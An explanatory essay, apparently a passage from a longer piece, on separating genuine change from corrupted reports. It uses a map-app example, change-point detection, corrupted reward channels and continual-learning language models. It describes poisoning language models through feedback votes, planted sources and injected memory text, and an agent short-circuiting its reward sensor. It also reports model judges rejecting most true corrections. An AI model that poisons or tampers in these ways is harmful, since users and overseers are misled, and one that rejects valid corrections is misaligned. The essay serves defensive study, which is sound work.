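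Now someone phones the pharmacy, and the person who answers says it is open. The probability of this answer is 0.1 if the pharmacy has closed, since the number might forward to another branch, and 0.95 if the rival has taken over the reports. The odds of closure to takeover change from 2 : 1 to 0.2 : 0.95, so the probability of a takeover rises to 83%. If nobody had answered, the probability of closure would have risen to 97%. The call can help tell a closure from a takeover, which a thousand more reports can't do, because the rival doesn't control the phone line.

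In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the account had nearly two million followers and that the Dow Jones index fell 0.9% before recovering almost as quickly. The message never appeared on the agency's own news wire, so anyone who could see the wire had an independent way to check the tweet.

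The ratio stays at two to one only if the rival imitates honest reports well. If the rival's accounts always say "closed", while one honest report in ten would still say "open", a takeover would be the more likely explanation after seven unanimous "closed" reports, and its probability would reach 80% after twenty. An adaptive attacker would avoid this by sending a few "open" reports.

### Copies of a report

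Copies add no evidence, so if five listing sites all repeated one user's report, the app should still estimate a 64% probability that nothing happened.

Usually the learner isn't sure whether reports share an origin. If it gives a probability c to all five being copies of one, and otherwise treats them as independent, the probability of the five reports under a hypothesis is

c × p + (1 − c) × p⁵

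where p is the probability of a single report.

| Chance that all five share an origin | Probability that nothing has happened |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 100% | 64% |

Even a 1% chance that five reports share an origin leaves the learner far less certain than if the reports were known to be independent. Finding out where the reports came from can therefore be more useful than collecting more.

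The most direct way to detect dependence is to find the first report and check whether later ones repeat its wording or odd details. A learner can also compare how sources did on past questions whose answers it now knows. Shared mistakes are better evidence of dependence than agreement alone, because two good sources will agree whenever both are right. If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1% of questions. If both are wrong on 6%, their errors have a correlation ρ of (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.56.

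For estimating an average, n sources whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. If ρ is about 0.55, ten sources are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above about 1.8. But past errors can't reveal sources that behave independently for years and coordinate only on the question that matters to an adversary.

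Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest counting independent chains of transmission instead of sources, but they haven't tested the idea. They take it from hadith scholarship, where a report is called *mutawatir* if it comes through so many independent chains that collusion on a falsehood is implausible.

### Detecting changes without chasing outliers

A related problem in statistics is *change-point detection*, which means using a stream of readings to detect when the process behind them has changed. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) describes a popular approach that keeps a probability for every possible *run length*, the time since the last change. The method updates these probabilities with each new reading, based on how well the past data in each run predicted it and on the chance that the run has ended in a change. If the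 readings since Tuesday are consistent with each other but not with earlier ones, most of the probability moves to a change on Tuesday.

A single wild reading can have the same effect, because a newly restarted model makes broad predictions and so gives that reading a higher probability than a model fitted to a long, stable run does. Altamirano and colleagues applied the standard method to the Dow Jones index on the day of the hoax tweet. It detected three changes, while their outlier-resistant version detected none. The index did fall, so those detections are false only if the user wants to find lasting shifts and not brief panics.

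Outlier-resistant filters limit how far any one reading can move an estimate. An ordinary *Kalman filter* tracks a changing quantity by moving its estimate part of the way towards each new reading. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, give each reading a weight that falls as the prediction error e grows:

w = 1 / (1 + e²/c²)

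Here c sets how large an error has to be before the filter becomes doubtful. The filter then treats the reading as if its noise had 1/w times the usual variance. If the estimate and the reading both have a variance of 1, and c is 2, the estimate moves as follows:

| Prediction error | Move of an ordinary filter | Move of the weighted filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

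No single reading can move the weighted filter's estimate by more than 0.71, so the filter also responds slowly to a real change. If the true value jumps by 10 and the filter's uncertainty stays the same, the weighted filter needs 18 readings to get within 1 of the new value, compared with 4 for the ordinary one. In practice it would catch up somewhat sooner, because discounting readings leaves its old estimate more uncertain. Duran-Martin and colleagues also consider a version that ignores any reading whose error exceeds a fixed threshold. If the true value jumps by much more than that threshold and stays there, this version may never adjust.

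Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, prove that weighting readings isn't enough to protect a model from outliers if the model can also infer a new regime. As an outlier gets more extreme, the model assigns a higher probability to a new regime having started. They solve this by letting the model switch regimes only between batches of several readings. Larger batches resist outliers better but delay the detection of real changes, and Yiu and colleagues call some delay inevitable.

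The delay can be substantial. In a test on readings from a borehole, *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (2016) reports delays of 21 to 27 readings for all but the last change, and notes that a setting that shortens the delay also makes the method less robust. Altamirano and colleagues found no added delay in their tests, so the added delay depends on the data and the method.

These methods are mainly for accidental errors, such as those from faulty sensors. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, consider an adversary who chooses the bad readings to hide a real change or create a false one. In their example, an existing outlier-resistant method found two changes in nearly four years of daily air pollution readings from Beijing. After Li and Yu contaminated some of the readings, the method missed both changes and found only the false one they had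 created. Their own method found the original two with or without the contamination.

Li and Yu also show that some changes are too small for any method to find. If a learner knows only the variance of the honest readings, an adversary who controls a share ε of the data can hide a jump of up to about 2√ε standard deviations. With 1% of the data, that is 0.2 standard deviations.

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this to detectors that must decide as the readings arrive. If the jump is small enough, a detector that limits false alarms to 5% has, in the worst case, at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. Some delay is unavoidable however large the jump is. If 10% of readings can be corrupt, six wild readings in a row happen by chance about once in a million times, so a detector that allows only one false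 alarm in a million has to wait for about six readings. At 30% corruption, it has to wait for about twelve.

Both papers assume the adversary controls less than half of the readings. Their methods can therefore tell a real change from scattered interference, but they offer no protection if the rival sends nearly all of the pharmacy reports.

### Corrupted rewards

An agent that learns from rewards has the same problem with its reward signal. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot discovering that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. In their model, every state of the world has a true reward, and a corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns it into the reward the agent observes.

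A robot provably can't detect the corruption from the observed rewards alone. Suppose its sensor shows 1 in the shower and 0.3 for baking a cake. The sensor could be working, or the shower could be worth 0 and the cake 0.7, with the sensor showing 1 minus the true reward. Every world has a mirror image like this with the same readings, and whatever the robot does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step. A strategy that does well in one world therefore does badly in the other.

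*Regret* is the true reward an agent loses by not knowing which world it is in. If any corruption is possible, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst strategy. Avoiding the shower doesn't solve the robot's problem, because the cake reading might be the corrupt one.

An agent can lose nearly all the reward it could have earned even when few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds with at most two corrupt states in which this can happen to an agent that trusts its rewards. It can also happen to a Bayesian agent that treats the rewards only as evidence and tries to correct for corruption. When 100 states might be corrupt, even though at most two are, both agents can lose an average of 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1.

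An agent can work out true rewards more easily if it can learn about a state while it is somewhere else. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the agent's readings. If the agent can learn a room's reward only by entering it, and sees 0 in the first room and 1 in the second, the true values could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If the agent can instead read both rewards from either room, and gets 0 and 1 each time, the true values must be 0 and 1, because any other answer would require both rooms to be corrupt.

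In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one state it knows to be safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt. If two states are corrupt, observations from five states are enough because at least three will be right, while observations from four could split evenly. The extra observations might come from a supervisor's occasional careful evaluations, or from stories that convey what people value.

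The majority rule requires a known limit on q that holds even when corruption in different places has a common cause. If five rooms share a sensor that an adversary has tampered with, all five votes are wrong.

### Language models that keep learning

Metales and Grabenheinrich tested several ways for a language model to decide which claims to learn while it is in use. The main student was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they repeated the key comparisons with two models of about 3 billion parameters. The student's original parameters stayed fixed, and all learning went into a small add-on that the system could restore to an earlier state.

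The stream of claims included 400 true facts about invented people, such as their birthplace or profession. In the main setting, lies made up 30% of the facts and lies combined. Half of the lies were about invented people, and half were about real facts the model knew. The surprise-driven learner absorbed nearly all the lies about known facts and 68–86% of those about invented people.

The researchers then added a judge that had to approve each claim. The number of lies the learner absorbed tracked the judge's mistakes almost one for one, so the learner was as reliable as its judge.

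The researchers had expected a regression test to be their main protection. It checked the model's existing knowledge after each batch and undid the update if too much of that knowledge had deteriorated. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, lies made up 14.7% of the learned claims with the test and 15.3% without it, but the test reduced the share of new facts learned from 67% to 40%. A lie about one fact hardly affects the model's answers about others, so the test couldn't identify which batches contained lies. Undoing a batch also discarded its true claims.

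Another check held back any claim that the original model rated as much less likely than its own answer. It held back 76% of lies about known facts, but also 27% of true new facts. It did not separate lies about invented people from truths about them, because the model had no information about those people. It also did no better than a simpler signal that ignored the claim and used only the model's confidence in its own answer.

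The researchers then added 100 genuine updates, in which a known fact had changed. The check held back 75% of the updates and 77% of the lies, which fits its near-chance score of 53% at ranking lies above updates. An attacker with a copy of the model could also submit only the 23% of the lies that passed the check.

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) describes a memory that learns from a single explanation and, by default, overrides the model's earlier belief when the two disagree. This works well when the explanation reflects a real change, but a lie can contradict the earlier belief just as much, and the memory would adopt it too.

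To rescue genuine updates, Metales and Grabenheinrich let the model learn a held-back claim if a trusted source stated the same thing. In the table, a simulated judge was right 90% of the time, and sources existed for half of the true claims:

| System | Genuine updates learned | New facts learned | Known-fact lies believed | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
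| Judge and conflict check | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| With the evidence route added | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |

No lie entered through the evidence route, but only because the researchers had assumed that attackers couldn't plant sources. When they planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the model believed 29% of those lies. The number of lies per 1,000 learned claims rose to 65, so adding the corrupted evidence route was worse than using the judge alone, which resulted in 41.

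The checks may also fail together. Real judges accepted 42 lies about known facts, and the conflict check would have caught 62% of them, compared with 77% of all such lies. This suggests that a lie is more likely to get past one check if it gets past the other. But the evidence is weak, because two judges had seen the same claims and the 42 cases contained only 28 different lies.

### False facts through user feedback

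Some developers train their models further on users' upvotes and downvotes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who could write prompts and vote on answers but couldn't write the answers. With 200 malicious examples among 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false statement about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a regression test on unrelated questions would probably have missed the attack.

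In another test, on false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples. With 100 of them among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time, up from a baseline of 34%. The honest examples concerned other subjects, so they did little to contradict the malicious ones.

These figures come from questions with two options and exaggerate how far the model's beliefs changed. When asked open-ended questions about the animal or the news, the model gave its original answers in most configurations. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, it produced the false content only 16% of the time. But an attack that promoted an insecure programming habit affected 60% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. They tested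 open models, and commercial systems may screen votes in ways that outsiders can't see.

### Changed minds and poisoned memories

A personal assistant that remembers its user faces a small version of the pharmacy problem whenever something contradicts its memory. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of a user who has always wanted detailed technical explanations. The assistant then reads a sentence saying that the user wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be joking. The sentence may also come from a document that an attacker wrote.

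Many assistants decide by looking at how recently something confirmed the old belief and which channel the new claim came through. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only these two features:

(share of fakes accepted) + (share of genuine changes rejected) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how much the two features differ between fakes and genuine changes when the attacker imitates genuine changes as well as possible. It runs from 0 for a perfect imitation to 1 for no overlap. If δ is 0.2, a rule that accepts only 10% of fakes must reject at least 70% of genuine changes.

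CAPTURE also uses the conversation history. It can revise a belief, limit it to one context, or quarantine the new claim. A quarantined claim can't affect any answer, and the system deletes it after about two weeks unless something confirms it. When the system is unsure what to do, it can ask the user, which avoids the limit by bringing in new information. If the best rule that doesn't ask is wrong 20% of the time, and the user's answers are wrong 5% of the time, asking is worthwhile as long as the interruption is less bad than a 15% chance of error.

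| Memory system | Attacks that succeed | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|
| Favours recent claims | 51.6% | 85.7% |
| Accepts claims only through the user's channel | 20.0% | 74.1% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% |

An adaptive attacker who had CAPTURE's parameters succeeded 24.7% of the time, compared with 22.1% against the channel rule. That difference is within statistical uncertainty, and CAPTURE still followed more of the genuine changes. The channel rule's main weakness was text the user had pasted from an attacker's document, because the channel label, like a source tag, records who delivered a sentence but not who wrote it. Such text got through 43.6% of the time in the ordinary tests.

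### An order of action

After five reports, the map app has to do something. Suppose that leaving a closed pharmacy on the map costs 1 unit, and that deleting an open one costs 10 because it is hard to undo. The app could instead add a label saying "may have closed", which deals with a real closure equally well but costs only 1 if the pharmacy is open. These are the expected costs, leaving out the cost of the call:

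| What the app does | Delete the listing | Add a label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Acts at once | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| Phones first, and acts only if nobody says it is open | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The app shouldn't delete the listing on the strength of the reports, although closure is twice as likely as a takeover. It should add the label at once if phoning would take too long. These figures suggest an order of action:

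1. **Hold.** Keep the old belief for any decision that is hard to undo, but record the reports and stop treating the belief as settled. More reports from the same source don't end the hold.
2. **Seek an independent channel.** Choose one that would give different results under change and corruption, and that the suspected adversary would find hard to reach. Decide what each result would mean before looking.
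3. **Make a reversible update.** Act on the likelier explanation in a way that the learner can undo. A language model could keep the new claim in a separate memory with a record of its origin, as Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest, before training on it.
4. **Recheck.** Set a date to consult an independent channel again. If the source turns out to be corrupt, undo the update and review what else the learner accepted from it.

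A learner that normally checks reports before acting on them should act first when waiting is dangerous. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds and find out afterwards whether it was a false alarm, because leaving takes little effort and is easy to undo. An adversary can also hide a real change from a learner that always waits, just by making the reports of it look suspicious.

An update is reversible only if its consequences are also reversible. For example, an app can quickly remove a label, but removing it doesn't bring back the customers who went elsewhere while the label was up.

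### Treating every correction as an attack

Reading about these attacks might lead a learner to distrust anything that contradicts its beliefs. This would protect it from many lies but also prevent it from correcting its mistakes.

Suppose that the app starts with a 30% probability that a rival controls the reports, and still gives only 2% to closure. The probability of closure then never rises above about 6%, however many reports arrive. An unanswered phone call should raise it to 55% if the rival has not interfered with the line. But if the app assigns a 50% chance that a rival who controls the reports also controls the line, the call raises the probability of closure only to 11%. If it assigns a 100% chance that such a rival controls every other channel, the probability of closure stays at about 6% whatever anyone finds.

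Adversaries sometimes control several channels, so the app can't assume that the second one is safe and should consider how hard it would be to control. Cutting off a pharmacy's phone is much harder than opening some accounts, and a visit to the shop would be harder still to fake. The app also has to count an unanswered call as evidence that the pharmacy may have closed. If it treats an unanswered call as proof of interference and an answered one as proof that the pharmacy is open, it makes the same mistake as Spee's witch-hunters, who took every result as confirmation of what they already believed.

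Metales and Grabenheinrich gave two language model judges a source and told them it was correct, but the judges still rejected 60–70% of genuine updates that contradicted their beliefs. They also rejected every true new fact that came without a source. Because they accepted at most 6% of the lies about known facts, they would have scored well on a test that counted only lies.

In the same runs, the stream contained 500 genuine updates and 424 lies about known facts. A learner that dismissed all of these contradictions as lies would have been wrong 54% of the time. The proportions would differ elsewhere, and a learner under heavy attack might be right to dismiss most contradictions. But a developer can't tell whether a learner is cautious or simply resists correction without also giving it true corrections and counting how many it accepts.
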